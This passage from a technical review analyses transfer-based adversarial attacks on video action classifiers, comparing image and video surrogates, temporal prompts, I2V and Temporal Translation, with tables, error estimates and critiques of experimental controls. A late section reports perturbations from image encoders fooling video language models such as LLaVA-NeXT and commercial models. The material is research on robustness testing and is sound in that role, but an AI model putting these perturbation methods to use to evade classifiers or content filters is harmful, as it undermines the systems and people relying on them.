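Training adjusts only the attention block, the temporal class token and the action classifier, about 7.7 million parameters for DINO, compared with 121.7 million in TimeSformer. Once trained, the adapted network needs about a quarter of the computation of eight separate passes through the original, because it processes only one frame in full. But the attacker first needs labelled videos and hardware for training. Naseer and colleagues used two A100 GPUs for the small datasets and sixteen for Kinetics-400.

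### An attack loss in two parts

The attacker maximises

L = −log p(y) − cos(c′, c)

Here p(y) is the probability that the action classifier assigns to the correct action y for the perturbed clip, and c and c′ are the final values of the image class token for the clean and perturbed inputs. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which I2V could not use. The second term is similar to I2V's objective, but it uses the network's final output instead of a middle layer.

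Gradients reach every frame through the attention block, so the perturbation on one frame depends on what the others contain. The randomly chosen frame also receives a gradient directly through its patches. Any image attack can use this loss. Naseer and colleagues tried four attacks with ε = 16, running the iterative ones for 20 steps.

### How much the transfer improves

The most effective of the four attacks combined momentum with input diversity. The table gives TimeSformer's accuracy after this attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Naseer and colleagues used 1,500 videos from each dataset, including those that TimeSformer already misclassified. TimeSformer's clean accuracy was 90.6% on UCF-101, 75.6% on Kinetics-400 and 45.1% on Something-Something v2.

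| Surrogate | Temporal prompts | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | no | 75.9% | 57.8% | 24.5% |
| DeiT-B | yes | 55.5% | 40.6% | 16.8% |
| DINO | no | 64.9% | 51.8% | 22.6% |
| DINO | yes | 45.2% | 35.8% | 15.8% |
| CLIP | no | 78.0% | 61.0% | 26.9% |
| CLIP | yes | 73.4% | 56.7% | 25.1% |

With DINO on UCF-101, the attack cut TimeSformer's correct answers by 28% without the prompts and by 50% with them (computed). The prompts also strengthened the attack on ResNet3D, a 3D-convolutional target, whose accuracy fell to 43.5% without them and 32.2% with them.

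Naseer and colleagues measured these gains against a fairly simple image attack, which uses no prompts and lowers the similarity of the final class token frame by frame. Wei and colleagues had found that attacking middle layers works better, at least in convolutional networks. Naseer and colleagues did not run I2V, so their results do not show how much the prompts would add to a well-tuned image attack.

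The gains also aren't larger on datasets that depend more on temporal information. With DINO, the share of TimeSformer's correct answers that the attack overturned rose by about 22 points on UCF-101 and 21 on Kinetics-400, but only 15 on Something-Something v2 (computed). If the prompts helped mainly by capturing movement, the gain should be largest on Something-Something v2. It may be smaller there because the adapted DINO network recognises only 17.4% of the clean clips, so the gradient of its classification loss is a poor guide to what identifies the action.

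### Why CLIP transfers worst

CLIP is the best action classifier of the three models but the worst surrogate. With temporal prompts it reaches 86.0% on clean UCF-101 videos, compared with 79.5% for DINO, yet its perturbations leave TimeSformer's accuracy at 73.4%. Its perturbations are weak even before any training on video, and they are also weak on photographs. Those from an adapted CLIP fooled eight image networks 55% to 76% of the time, compared with 84% to 96% for those from DINO.

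Naseer and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on text. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar features, and the perturbations computed on it contain visible traces of lettering. These patterns disturb CLIP but may have little effect on a network that never learned from text. To measure this bias toward text, they compared each network's image features with CLIP's text features for the correct label. The cosine similarity was 0.31 for CLIP, 0.005 for DeiT-B and 0.002 for DINO.

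The lettering suggests that text may be related to transfer, but the cosine similarities are little evidence of this. CLIP is trained to make its image and text features similar, and there is no reason to expect features from a separately trained network to align with CLIP's. DeiT and DINO would therefore score near zero whether or not text had anything to do with transfer.

The training pictures are another possible explanation. The three networks share an architecture, but DeiT and DINO learned from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from a different and much larger collection. TimeSformer normally starts from ImageNet weights too, as the training details in *VidConv* (2022) show, so DeiT and DINO may have more in common with it than CLIP does. Training the same transformer on ImageNet pictures with captions would help separate the two explanations.

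CLIP perturbations can transfer well to other targets. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used many CLIP models as surrogates to compute one universal perturbation that fools other CLIP encoders and the vision-language models built on them. So CLIP probably did poorly here because it was a bad match for these particular targets. Later work gives some support to DINO's good results. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a perturbation generator on the features of transformers trained without labels, and reports better transfer than earlier methods across several architectures.

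### Is it time, or the labels?

Adding temporal prompts gives the attack three advantages at once. The surrogate combines frames, it has learned from the target's own training videos, and the attacker uses the correct action label. The label alone can make a large difference, even for a single still frame.

*Toy example 6: knowing what to remove.* A frame has two features, with values of 4 for a lawn and 3 for a ball. The target labels the clip "throwing a ball" whenever the ball feature is above 1. The attacker can move the features by a distance of at most 3. The lowest cosine with the clean features is then 0.8, which two points reach: (4, 0) and (1.12, 3.84). Moving to (4, 0) removes the ball and changes the target's label. Moving to (1.12, 3.84) removes most of the lawn but strengthens the ball, so the label stays. The cosine loss is the same at both points, so an attacker using it has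 no reason to prefer one. An attacker with an action classifier and the right label would always lower the ball feature.

In an appendix, Naseer and colleagues come close to testing this. They trained DINO's prompts on one dataset and attacked targets trained on another, using only a cosine loss and no labels. They present the test as an attack on an unknown task, but it also shows what the prompts contribute without the other two advantages. The table lists the target's accuracy under attack beside the earlier results.

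| Target | No prompts, no labels | Prompts from Kinetics-400, no labels | Prompts from Something-Something v2, no labels | Prompts from the target's dataset, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer, UCF-101 | 64.9% | 63.2% | 62.9% | 45.2% |
| ResNet3D, UCF-101 | 43.5% | 41.5% | 42.6% | 32.2% |
| TimeSformer, HMDB-51 | 23.1% | 22.9% | 21.6% | 7.3% |
| ResNet3D, HMDB-51 | 16.7% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 10.6% |

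The columns are comparable in most respects. All use DINO, the same kind of attack, and targets with identical clean accuracies. The HMDB-51 test videos must also be the same, because they are the whole validation set. The appendix does not restate the budget or number of steps, but nothing in it suggests that they changed.

Averaged over the four rows, the full attack lowers accuracy by 13.2 points more than the attack without prompts. The label-free version lowers it by only 1.2 points more with prompts from Kinetics-400 and 1.3 with prompts from Something-Something v2 (computed). With 1,500 videos, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so each of the label-free differences could easily be due to chance. All eight are in the same direction, which suggests a small real gain. Prompts trained on the dataset that depends most on movement did no better than the others.

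So temporal prompts alone explain little of the improvement. The rest is harder to explain, because the test removed the labels and the target's training data together. Two more runs would separate their effects. The first would keep the prompts trained on UCF-101 but use only the cosine loss. The second would drop the prompts, train a plain action classifier on the averaged class tokens of separate frames, and attack that classifier with labels. If the second run brought TimeSformer close to 45%, the image transformer would not have needed to learn anything about time.

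Labels and matching data do not always make an attack effective either. Naseer and colleagues also adapted the networks to rendered views of 3D objects, using the views in place of frames. The DINO attack had the object labels and the target's training data, but the target's accuracy on shaded views fell only from 80.2% to 78.6%. CLIP had the same advantages on video and gained less than 5 points on UCF-101. How much the labels help seems to depend on how well the surrogate's features match the target's.

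### Do the prompts carry the order of the frames?

Naseer and colleagues shuffled the frames of clean clips and measured the adapted networks' accuracy again. It fell by at most 1.7 points for any network on any dataset, and in some cases rose slightly. They regard this as a strength, since the networks tolerate changes in timing, but it also suggests that the prompts contain little information about frame order.

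A small drop means little on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 but more on Something-Something, where *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) had already found frame order to be critical. *Time Is MattEr* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran the same test on ordinary video transformers, including Motionformer, which follows patches as they move through a clip.

| Network, on Something-Something v2 | Frames in order | Frames shuffled |
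|---|---|---|
| DINO with temporal prompts | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| DeiT-B with temporal prompts | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| CLIP with temporal prompts | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| TimeSformer, 8 frames | 59.1% | 46.4% |
| Motionformer-L, 32 frames | 68.1% | 40.7% |

A network that starts at 17% accuracy can't fall as far, but the contrast remains in relative terms. With shuffling, TimeSformer loses about 21% of its correct answers and Motionformer-L about 40%, while the adapted networks lose 2% to 4% (computed). Yun and colleagues in fact criticised TimeSformer for relying too little on order, and a version that reads 64 frames fell only from 62.0% to 55.1%.

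The adapted networks' accuracy in the first column is low mostly because of frozen weights. A network in *VidConv* that only pools features from separate frames reaches 39.8% on the same dataset when all its weights are trained, so a network can do much better than 17% without using the order of the frames.

The adapted networks may be unable to detect frame order. Attention treats its inputs as an unordered set unless something marks their positions, and the description of the method includes no marker for a frame's position in the clip. Without one, shuffling the frames would only reorder the temporal prompts, leaving their final average unchanged. The small changes in the table would then come from the random choice of frames. The prompts could still carry information about the whole clip, such as which objects appear in several frames, and the paper's attention maps do show the temporal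 class token concentrating on the action.

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling frames had little effect on how clean videos were classified but greatly weakened white-box perturbations. A target model can therefore be sensitive to the order of the perturbations even when it doesn't need the order of the frames. To find out whether this happens with TimeSformer, one would have to swap the finished perturbations between frames and see whether its accuracy recovers, because accuracy on clean clips cannot show it.

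### More frames, and training the whole network

Naseer and colleagues give two more results to support their interpretation that the attack works because it combines an image representation with a video one.

They increased the number of temporal prompts from 8 to 16 and then 32. With DINO, TimeSformer's accuracy on UCF-101 fell from 45.2% to 42.9% and then 30.2%. With DeiT-B, it fell from 55.5% to 51.4% and then 21.5%. They conclude that more temporal information improves transfer. But each prompt stands for one frame, so the number of frames also rose. They don't report an attack without prompts on the longer clips, or the target's clean accuracy on them. If the target also received more frames, that could explain part of the drop. Most of the improvement comes between 16 and 32 prompts, which is odd if each extra frame just adds information about movement.

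Training the whole network on video along with the prompts, instead of freezing its weights, made it a better action classifier but generally a worse surrogate. With DINO as the surrogate, TimeSformer kept 56.3% accuracy on UCF-101 under attack, compared with 45.2% when the weights were frozen. For DeiT-B the figures were 59.3% and 55.5%, but on HMDB-51 the fully trained DeiT-B was very slightly the better surrogate.

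Their explanation is that training on video overwrites what the network learned from photographs, which makes the cosine term in the loss less useful. This is plausible and fits the larger drop with DINO, which learned its features without labels. Testing the attack with each term of the loss separately would make the explanation more convincing, but they do not report this. The fully trained DINO still did better than the attack without prompts, at 56.3% against 64.9%, but it also had the labels and the target's training data.

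This result and CLIP's are both reasons not to choose a surrogate by how well it recognises actions. They show that a surrogate can learn the target's task more accurately and yet transfer less well, but not that temporal information is useless.

### What later attacks do instead

More recent attacks mostly account for time in other ways. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* uses BLIP-2, an image-language model, to attack four video language models without any training. BLIP-2 encodes each selected frame separately. The attacker then averages the features over time at each patch position, and over space within each frame, and lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed averages. Further loss terms disrupt the part of BLIP-2 that links images to text.

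This attack made the targets answer wrongly on 57.98% of the questions they had got right, compared with 35.80% for I2V with CLIP as the surrogate. Here too, the attacks differed in several ways, including the surrogate and the use of text. The role of the answers is easier to judge. The attack normally uses captions written from each question and its correct answer. In a run with weaker settings, replacing these captions with the bare question lowered the average success rate only from 49.36% to 48.34%, so an attacker could do almost as well without the answers. The captions are used in only one of the loss terms, so we can't infer from this how much the action labels mattered in the attack by Naseer and colleagues.

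*From Pretrain to Pain* objects to attacks that assume the attacker knows the target's dataset and label space, because in practice the attacker often doesn't. The full attack with temporal prompts makes this assumption. The 2025 attack through open video models avoids it and needs no further training, but it doesn't use an image model as the surrogate.

Better ways of adapting image transformers to video now exist. *PKS^4* (2026) describes several, including ST-Adapter and AIM, which insert small trainable modules throughout a frozen image network, and proposes using a single module partway through. In these designs the frames exchange information inside the network, whereas temporal prompts only enter at its input. Using them as surrogates would test more fairly whether learning about time helps an attacker, particularly if the control were the same network trained on shuffled frames.

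The original gain also needs to be replicated on newer targets. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks under one protocol, but the attacks include neither temporal prompts nor I2V.

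## Measured transfer to convolutional and transformer targets

Averaging over the six targets hides large differences between them. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the I2V attack of Wei and colleagues fooled TPN-50 on 90.25% of the Kinetics-400 videos but NL-101, a non-local network, on only 56.25%. On UCF-101, success rates ranged from 50.49% to 71.28%. The table lists these 2021 results beside those from a 2023 rerun by Wang and colleagues, who used the published code. The number in each target's name is the depth of its backbone, the 3D ResNet that computes most of its features.

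| Target | Kinetics-400, original | Kinetics-400, rerun | UCF-101, original | UCF-101, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-101 | 56.25% | 58.25% | 71.28% | 64.36% |
| NL-50 | 64.50% | 63.75% | 60.39% | 58.42% |
| SlowFast-101 | 74.75% | 76.50% | 50.49% | 55.45% |
| SlowFast-50 | 77.00% | 75.75% | 57.42% | 63.37% |
| TPN-101 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 61.38% | 59.41% |
| TPN-50 | 90.25% | 91.25% | 71.28% | 66.34% |

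On Kinetics-400, I2V fooled the two TPN networks most often, even though their clean accuracy of about 79% is the highest of the six targets. It fooled the two non-local networks least often, and their clean accuracy is the lowest, at about 75%.

### Does the shared backbone favour a ResNet surrogate?

All six targets have a 3D ResNet backbone, so an image ResNet may be unusually well matched to them. The next table, computed from the original results, compares ResNet-101 with the average of the other three surrogates (AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-16) for each target design.

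| Target design | Kinetics-400, ResNet-101 | Kinetics-400, other three | UCF-101, ResNet-101 | UCF-101, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local | 60.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| SlowFast | 75.9% | 60.1% | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| TPN | 88.8% | 62.1% | 66.3% | 31.2% |

ResNet-101 leads by 15 to 17 points against the non-local and SlowFast networks on both datasets. Against TPN, it leads by 27 points on Kinetics-400 and 35 on UCF-101. The rerun shows a similar pattern, except that the lead against SlowFast on UCF-101 grows to 23 points.

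A shared backbone cannot be the whole explanation, because the non-local and SlowFast networks have it too. TPN's features may stay closer to those of an image ResNet, though nobody has tested this. Wang and colleagues note that TPN-101 keeps the same number of frames throughout, so a feature in its middle layers may still belong mostly to one frame.

The surrogate need not be a ResNet, since DenseNet-121 did better than ResNet-101 on Kinetics-400 with plain I2V. But DenseNet also passes early features directly to later layers, so this is only a mild test of a different design. A stricter test would use video networks without a ResNet backbone as targets. The studies by Wei, Wang and Kim and their colleagues attacked only these six designs, Kim's with a universal perturbation, so none of them measured how well perturbations made on an image ResNet transfer to such networks.

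### How far to trust a single rate

Wei and colleagues tested one video per class, or 101 videos for UCF-101 and 400 for Kinetics-400. If the true success rate is p and the videos are a random sample of size n, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 65%, the 95% margin is about ±9 points with 101 videos and ±5 with 400. The margin for the difference between two targets is about ±13 points with 101 videos and ±7 with 400, or somewhat less because both targets are tested on the same videos (all computed).

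With these margins, even if all six targets were equally easy to fool, their highest and lowest measured rates on UCF-101 would be about 12 points apart on average. The original results span 21 points, which chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty, but the rerun spans only 11. SlowFast-101 had the lowest rate both times, but the UCF-101 results otherwise give little basis for ranking the targets.

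The Kinetics-400 ranking is much more reliable. Chance would typically produce a spread of 5 or 6 points, but the two runs had spreads of 34 and 33. The order of the targets was also the same in both runs, except that the two SlowFast networks swapped places.

I2V has no random step, so the same code should give almost the same result on the same videos and trained targets, and any larger difference must come from the choice of videos, the targets or the software. Counting the four-network ensemble as a fifth surrogate, the original experiment and the rerun give 30 pairs of rates to compare on each dataset. The paired rates differ by an average of 3.8 points on UCF-101, with a maximum of 8.9 for the ensemble against TPN-101, and by an average of 1.3 points on Kinetics-400, with a maximum of 5.0. Two fresh samples of videos would differ by more on average, about 5.4 points on UCF-101 and 2.7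 on Kinetics-400 (computed). The rerun therefore gives no sign of a fault in the original experiment, but a gain of a few points on UCF-101 means little unless it recurs across many targets.

These margins omit two other sources of error. The researchers trained each target only once, and a copy trained from a different random start might be easier or harder to fool. They also kept only videos that all six targets classified correctly. These videos are probably easier than average, with a wider gap between the scores for the correct label and the other labels, so the attack might succeed more often on all the videos that a given target gets right.

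### TimeSformer and a 3D ResNet

The best available figures for a transformer target come from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (2023). Naseer and colleagues mainly studied adding temporal prompts, but they also used unmodified image transformers to attack TimeSformer and a 3D-convolutional network, ResNet3D. The results below are for plain DINO with the attack that combines momentum and input diversity.

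Naseer and colleagues report accuracy rather than attack success. Because the targets' clean accuracies differ widely, the last column shows the relative drop, which is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes (computed).

| Dataset | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | TimeSformer | 90.6% | 64.9% | 28% |
| UCF-101 | ResNet3D | 79.9% | 43.5% | 46% |
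| HMDB-51 | TimeSformer | 59.1% | 23.1% | 61% |
| HMDB-51 | ResNet3D | 45.4% | 16.7% | 63% |
| Kinetics-400 | TimeSformer | 75.6% | 51.8% | 31% |
| Kinetics-400 | ResNet3D | 60.5% | 27.6% | 54% |
| Something-Something v2 | TimeSformer | 45.1% | 22.6% | 50% |
| Something-Something v2 | ResNet3D | 26.7% | 13.7% | 49% |

The relative drop is close to the success rate that Wei and colleagues report, but not identical to it. Let C be the clean accuracy and A the accuracy under attack. Let s be the attack's success rate on videos that the target first classified correctly, and r the share of initially misclassified videos that the perturbation happens to correct. Then

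A = C(1 − s) + (1 − C)r

and rearranging gives

(C − A)/C = s − r(1 − C)/C

Since r cannot be negative, the relative drop on the left is a lower bound on s. The two are equal only if the perturbation never corrects a mistake.

How loose the bound is depends on C. If the perturbation corrects one misclassified video in twenty, perhaps because the right label was a close second, the true success rates on Kinetics-400 would be 33% for TimeSformer and 58% for ResNet3D, close to those in the table. On Something-Something v2, where ResNet3D classifies few videos correctly to begin with, they would be 56% for TimeSformer and 62% for ResNet3D. The success rates on that dataset could therefore differ more than the near-tie in the table suggests. Counting the outcome for each video separately would show whether they do.

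Sampling error is smaller here than in the I2V experiments because Naseer and colleagues used about 1,500 videos per dataset. The margin of error for the Kinetics-400 drops is about ±3 points (computed), so sampling error does not explain the 23-point gap between the two networks.

These rates are not directly comparable to I2V's. I2V attacks middle layers, mostly of convolutional networks, and Wei and colleagues counted successes on a set of easier videos. TimeSformer's 31% and NL-101's 56% therefore come from different surrogates, attacks, videos and counting methods, as well as different targets.

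### Why two networks cannot settle the comparison

Naseer and colleagues conclude that divided space-time attention, which TimeSformer uses, is more robust than 3D convolution. The UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 results fit this. The case is even stronger because DINO is also a transformer, with the same patch size as TimeSformer, which should help the attack on TimeSformer more than the one on ResNet3D.

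However, the gap nearly disappears on HMDB-51 and Something-Something v2. The two networks also differ in many ways other than their use of attention or convolution. TimeSformer is 11 to 18 points more accurate on every dataset, and it normally starts from ImageNet weights. A more accurate network may have a wider margin between its scores for the correct label and the next best, so the same perturbation would change fewer of its predictions.

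In an appendix to the same paper, Naseer and colleagues report attacks on a third target, I3D, and the results show how much two convolutional networks can differ. The attacks used DINO with prompts trained on Kinetics-400 without action labels. The prompts add little in this setting, so the results should be close to those for plain DINO. The relative drops are computed.

| Target | UCF-101, clean | UCF-101, attacked | Relative drop, UCF-101 | Relative drop, HMDB-51 |
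|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 90.6% | 63.2% | 30% | 61% |
| ResNet3D | 79.9% | 41.5% | 48% | 65% |
| I3D | 79.7% | 13.2% | 83% | 81% |

I3D and ResNet3D have almost the same clean accuracy on UCF-101, yet I3D's relative loss of accuracy under attack is 35 points larger. That difference is about twice the gap between ResNet3D and TimeSformer. Neither clean accuracy nor the use of 3D convolution alone explains why I3D is so fragile. If I3D had been the only convolutional target, transformers would have looked far more robust than they do here.

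Transformers showed no general advantage in VCR-Bench, a wider comparison from 2026, although it used a different kind of attack. Plinskiy and colleagues attacked 19 video classifiers on Kinetics-400, mostly with direct access to the target's gradients. The average attack success rate was 64% against the seven convolutional networks and 66% against the twelve that rely mainly on transformers (computed). R(2+1)D had the lowest clean accuracy and the highest attack success rate of the 19. Naseer and colleagues cite the same paper on spatiotemporal convolutions that R(2+1)D comes from as the source of ResNet3D, their convolutional target, so that target may have been unusually weak for a convolutional network.

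A fair test would need several convolutional and several transformer networks, trained on the same data from comparable starting weights, with similar clean accuracy. Each network would then be tested on the same perturbations made on image classifiers.

### How much would random noise achieve?

These results don't show how much of the damage depends on the surrogate. Changing every value in every frame by up to 16 grey levels might sometimes fool a video network even if the direction of the change were random. Adding random noise of the same size to the same videos and counting the errors would test this.

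The results for different attacks on plain DINO make this control look important. The table gives relative drops on Kinetics-400 (computed).

| Attack computed on DINO | TimeSformer | ResNet3D |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 28% | 60% |
| Iterated (PGD) | 14% | 30% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 28% | 50% |
| Iterated, with momentum and input diversity | 31% | 54% |

The one-step attack did about twice as much damage as the plain iterated one, and it also did more on the other three datasets, against both targets. Against ResNet3D, it beat the most elaborate attack on every dataset except Something-Something v2. Wei and colleagues found a similar advantage for one-step attacks computed on video networks.

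Overfitting to the surrogate is the usual explanation, but the size of the perturbation may matter too. FGSM moves every value by the full 16 levels, while an iterated attack can leave many values short of the limit because their gradients keep changing sign. If ResNet3D is sensitive to any large, grainy perturbation, FGSM will work well against it almost regardless of the perturbation's direction.

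A one-step attack with a cosine loss also can't get a direction from the clean frame, because the loss has no gradient there. I2V starts from a tiny offset for this reason, and a one-step attack must do the same. Its direction then depends partly on the offset, so a random offset makes the perturbation partly random.

The perturbation's direction still matters, since the results vary with the surrogate. One-step attacks computed on three sizes of the image transformer DeiT left ResNet3D with 25.0% to 25.7% accuracy on UCF-101. The surrogate's size made practically no difference, although the largest DeiT has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. Attacks computed on DINO left 32.0% accuracy, and those on CLIP left 38.5%. All five perturbations can use the same budget in full, so the 13-point gap between DeiT and CLIP must come mostly from their direction. It is unknown how much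 more even the CLIP perturbation lowers accuracy than pure noise would.

Dispersion reduction can partly substitute for a noise control, since Wei and colleagues ran it with the same surrogates, budget and optimiser settings as I2V. On Kinetics-400 it fooled NL-101 on 17% to 26% of videos, depending on the surrogate, and the two SlowFast networks on 36% to 52%. NL-101 was the hardest of the six targets to fool for both methods with every surrogate. It may simply tolerate disturbances of this size better than the others, in which case its resistance to I2V has little to do with how well an image network's features match its own.

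Dispersion reduction is a designed attack, and it could do more or less damage than noise. Two controls that need less computation would be more informative. The first changes every value by +16 or −16 at random. The second adds each video's I2V perturbation to a different video, which keeps its texture and strength but breaks its link to the frames it was made for. Suppose I2V fools 75 of 100 videos and random noise fools 30 of the same 100. The surrogate's gradients would then account for at least 45 of the successes. If noise fooled 60 videos on another target with the same I2V result, that minimum would be only 15.

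### Any wrong label, at one budget

All the I2V rates are for untargeted attacks, so any wrong label counts as a success. In Wei and colleagues' example, the target model labels a clip of someone catching or throwing a baseball as abseiling, but catching or throwing a softball, another Kinetics-400 class, would have counted just as much. Any wrong label may be enough to evade a filter that searches for one action, but a 90% untargeted success rate gives almost no indication of whether an attacker could make the clip look like one particular action. Reporting whether the correct label remains among the target model's top five would help to separate near misses from complete failures.

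The I2V and plain DINO results also all use a single budget, ε = 16. Success rates at smaller budgets cannot be estimated by scaling these results down, because halving the budget need not halve the success rate, and targets may respond differently. TPN-50's rate on Kinetics-400 is already near the maximum, so at ε = 8 it could stay high while NL-101's falls sharply, or the two rates could move closer together. Testing each target at several budgets would show which happens. It would also make the older results easier to compare with recent work, since both VCR-Bench and *From Pretrain to Pain* use ε = 8 in their main experiments.

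### Newer transformer targets

TimeSformer dates from 2021. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published measurements of how well perturbations made on image models fool action classifiers built on VideoMAE, Video Swin, InternVideo or V-JEPA. Two lines of recent work come close.

VCR-Bench covers several of these targets but not this kind of attack. The table shows some of its results, averaged over the attacks that Plinskiy and colleagues ran on each network. They describe these attacks as adaptive and targeted.

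| Target | Clean accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% |
| TPN | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Video Swin | 74.8% | 62.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% |
| VideoMAE | 76.7% | 69.1% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% |

Apart from TAdaFormer, the newer transformers in the table are not meaningfully more robust than TimeSformer. The experiments used 100 videos, so differences of a few percentage points between targets are well within sampling error. The averages also combine attacks of very different strength. Without a defence, success across all models ranged from 9.6% for one attack to 93.0% for another. Plinskiy and colleagues say that some networks can be incompatible with some attacks. If that happened here, the averages for different networks would cover different sets of attacks.

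The results suggest that robustness depends more on how a network combines evidence across frames than on whether it is convolutional or a transformer. The attack success rate was by far the lowest on TAdaFormer, which adapts its processing over time. But the networks also differ in training data and size, and no experiment changed only how a network combines evidence across frames.

These rates also don't show how well an attack will transfer. TPN is among the more resistant targets in VCR-Bench, yet it was the easiest of the six targets for I2V to fool with a ResNet-101 surrogate on Kinetics-400. An attack that uses the target's gradients finds the changes that network is most sensitive to, while a transferred perturbation works only if the surrogate is sensitive to similar changes.

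The other recent evidence tests image-made perturbations on a different kind of target, video language models. In 2025, *From Pretrain to Pain* computed perturbations on SigLIP, an image encoder trained with text, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about actions. The full attack changed 76.06% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers to wrong ones, and the momentum attack alone changed 67.61%. However, LLaVA-NeXT uses a SigLIP encoder, so the attacker had access to an important part of the target. The published rates are consistent with a total of 71 questions, which would give the 76% figure a margin of about ±10 points (computed).

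Success fell to 48.8% on Gemini-2.0-flash and 33.3% on GPT5-mini, two commercial models whose components the attacker did not have, even with the perturbation budget doubled to ε = 16. Each figure comes from at most 100 videos. Language models can also change their answer when asked the same question twice, so a control that repeats the question on the clean video is as necessary here as a noise control.

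None of these results measures how often the same perturbations would fool an action classifier. A language model also uses the question and the answer options, and it may combine frames differently from a classifier trained on a fixed list of actions.

The missing measurement would now be fairly easy to make. VCR-Bench already includes VideoMAE, Video Swin and two versions of InternVideo, and it now supports new attacks, UCF-101 and Something-Something v2. One could compute I2V perturbations on a ResNet and on DINO, test every target on the same perturbed clips, and repeat the test with random noise. About 700 videos would be enough to measure a difference between two targets to within 5 points (computed).

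## Image surrogates compared with video surrogates

In most experiments from 2021 to 2023, perturbations made on a good image classifier transferred better than those made on video networks. A video network might seem better suited as a surrogate because it has learned to recognise actions, it can output the correct label, and its gradients depend on neighbouring frames. Video surrogates did better when the attacker changed their features as well as raising the classification loss, or when they shared a design or weights with the target.

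### Why perturbations overfit a video surrogate

In the supplement to the I2V paper, Wei and colleagues used three video networks as surrogates and counted only attacks on targets of a different design. The basic iterative method (BIM) succeeded 7.67% to 18.37% of the time, depending on the surrogate and dataset, compared with 29.70% to 58.87% for the one-step FGSM. Extra steps also reduce transfer between image networks, but the loss is much larger between these video networks. As with the attacks on DINO, part of FGSM's lead may come from the size of its perturbation.

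In the paper that introduced Temporal Translation, Wei and colleagues blame differences in how video networks use time. If two networks rely on different moments of a clip, a perturbation fitted to the first network's moments may miss the second's. To check this, they ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by importance to each of their six networks. They measured importance in three ways:

- the strength of a heat map (Grad-CAM) that marks the regions supporting the network's answer
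- the rise in the loss when a blank frame replaces the original
- the rise in the loss when the average of the two neighbouring frames replaces it

They then compared each pair of networks with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both networks rank the frames identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlations were low.

This fits their explanation, but the correlations could also be low because the rankings are mostly noise. Replacing one of 32 similar frames may hardly change the loss. Ranking the frames with two separately trained copies of one network would show how high the correlation can go. The one-frame attacks described earlier give firmer support, because in those attacks I3D and SlowFast were weakest at different, regularly spaced positions.

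### Averaging gradients over shifted clips

Temporal Translation makes the perturbation depend less on where each frame falls in the surrogate's input. At each step, the attacker shifts the perturbed clip by up to L frames in either direction, with frames that leave one end re-entering at the other. The attacker computes a gradient for each shifted clip, moves it back into the original frame order, and takes a weighted average:

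g = Σᵢ wᵢ S₋ᵢ(∇J(Sᵢ(x + δ), y)), for i from −L to L

Here Sᵢ shifts a clip by i frames and wᵢ is the weight of that shift. The perturbation moves with its frames, whereas the C3D attack shifted the perturbation relative to the video to prepare for an unknown starting frame.

*Toy example 7: one pixel at four positions.* Suppose a surrogate is especially sensitive to every fourth frame. Raising one pixel value in a certain frame by 1 raises the loss by 4 when the frame is at a sensitive position, and lowers the loss by 2 at each of the other three positions. An ordinary attack on a clip where the frame is at the sensitive position raises the pixel value. Temporal Translation lowers it, because the average change in loss over all four positions is (4 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −0.5. Lowering the value is worse against the surrogate but probably better against a target whose sensitive frames lie elsewhere.

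Wei and colleagues used L = 7, which gives 15 clips per step, and weights that follow a bell curve, with about 17% on the unshifted clip. If a network's sensitivity repeats every four frames, as in the I3D and SlowFast versions in the one-frame study, each of the four positions receives almost exactly a quarter of the total weight (both figures are calculated from the weights). The method may therefore work by evening out the surrogate's fixed sampling pattern, whether or not networks also differ in which moments of an action they rely on.

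The choice of shifts matters more than the weights. With NL-101 as the surrogate, shifts to nearby positions gave average success rates of 65.56% for the one-step attack and 43.37% for the ten-step attack. Moving frames to random positions lowered these to 58.06% and 23.25%, and shifts of about half a clip gave similarly low rates. A small shift leaves most of the movement intact, while random reordering produces gradients for a clip with quite different motion. Weighting all shifts equally instead of by the bell curve lowered success rates by less than 2 points.

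The method helped most when combined with momentum. It raised the momentum attack's average over three surrogates from 33.58% to 44.80% on UCF-101 and from 40.60% to 63.50% on Kinetics-400. The paper's headline averages are 48.60% and 61.56%, apparently for the one-step version. All these averages include targets of the same design as the surrogate, such as NL-50 when the surrogate is NL-101. I2V with ResNet-101 scored about 13 points above the headline averages on both datasets, without the advantage of same-design targets.

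### The comparison on equal targets

Published averages for image and video surrogates often cover different targets. The supplement's average for each video surrogate leaves out the two targets of the same design, while I2V's averages cover all six. The table therefore averages I2V's published rates over the same four targets (computed). TAP ("transferable adversarial perturbations") is an attack that raises the classification loss and also pushes a network's intermediate features away from their clean values.

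| Dataset and video surrogate | BIM | FGSM | Temporal Translation | TAP | I2V with ResNet-101, same targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, NL-101 | 10.93% | 41.31% | 44.62% | 43.81% | 82.3% |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast-101 | 11.62% | 46.93% | 40.56% | 50.87% | 74.6% |
| Kinetics-400, TPN-101 | 18.37% | 58.87% | 20.31% | 62.62% | 68.1% |
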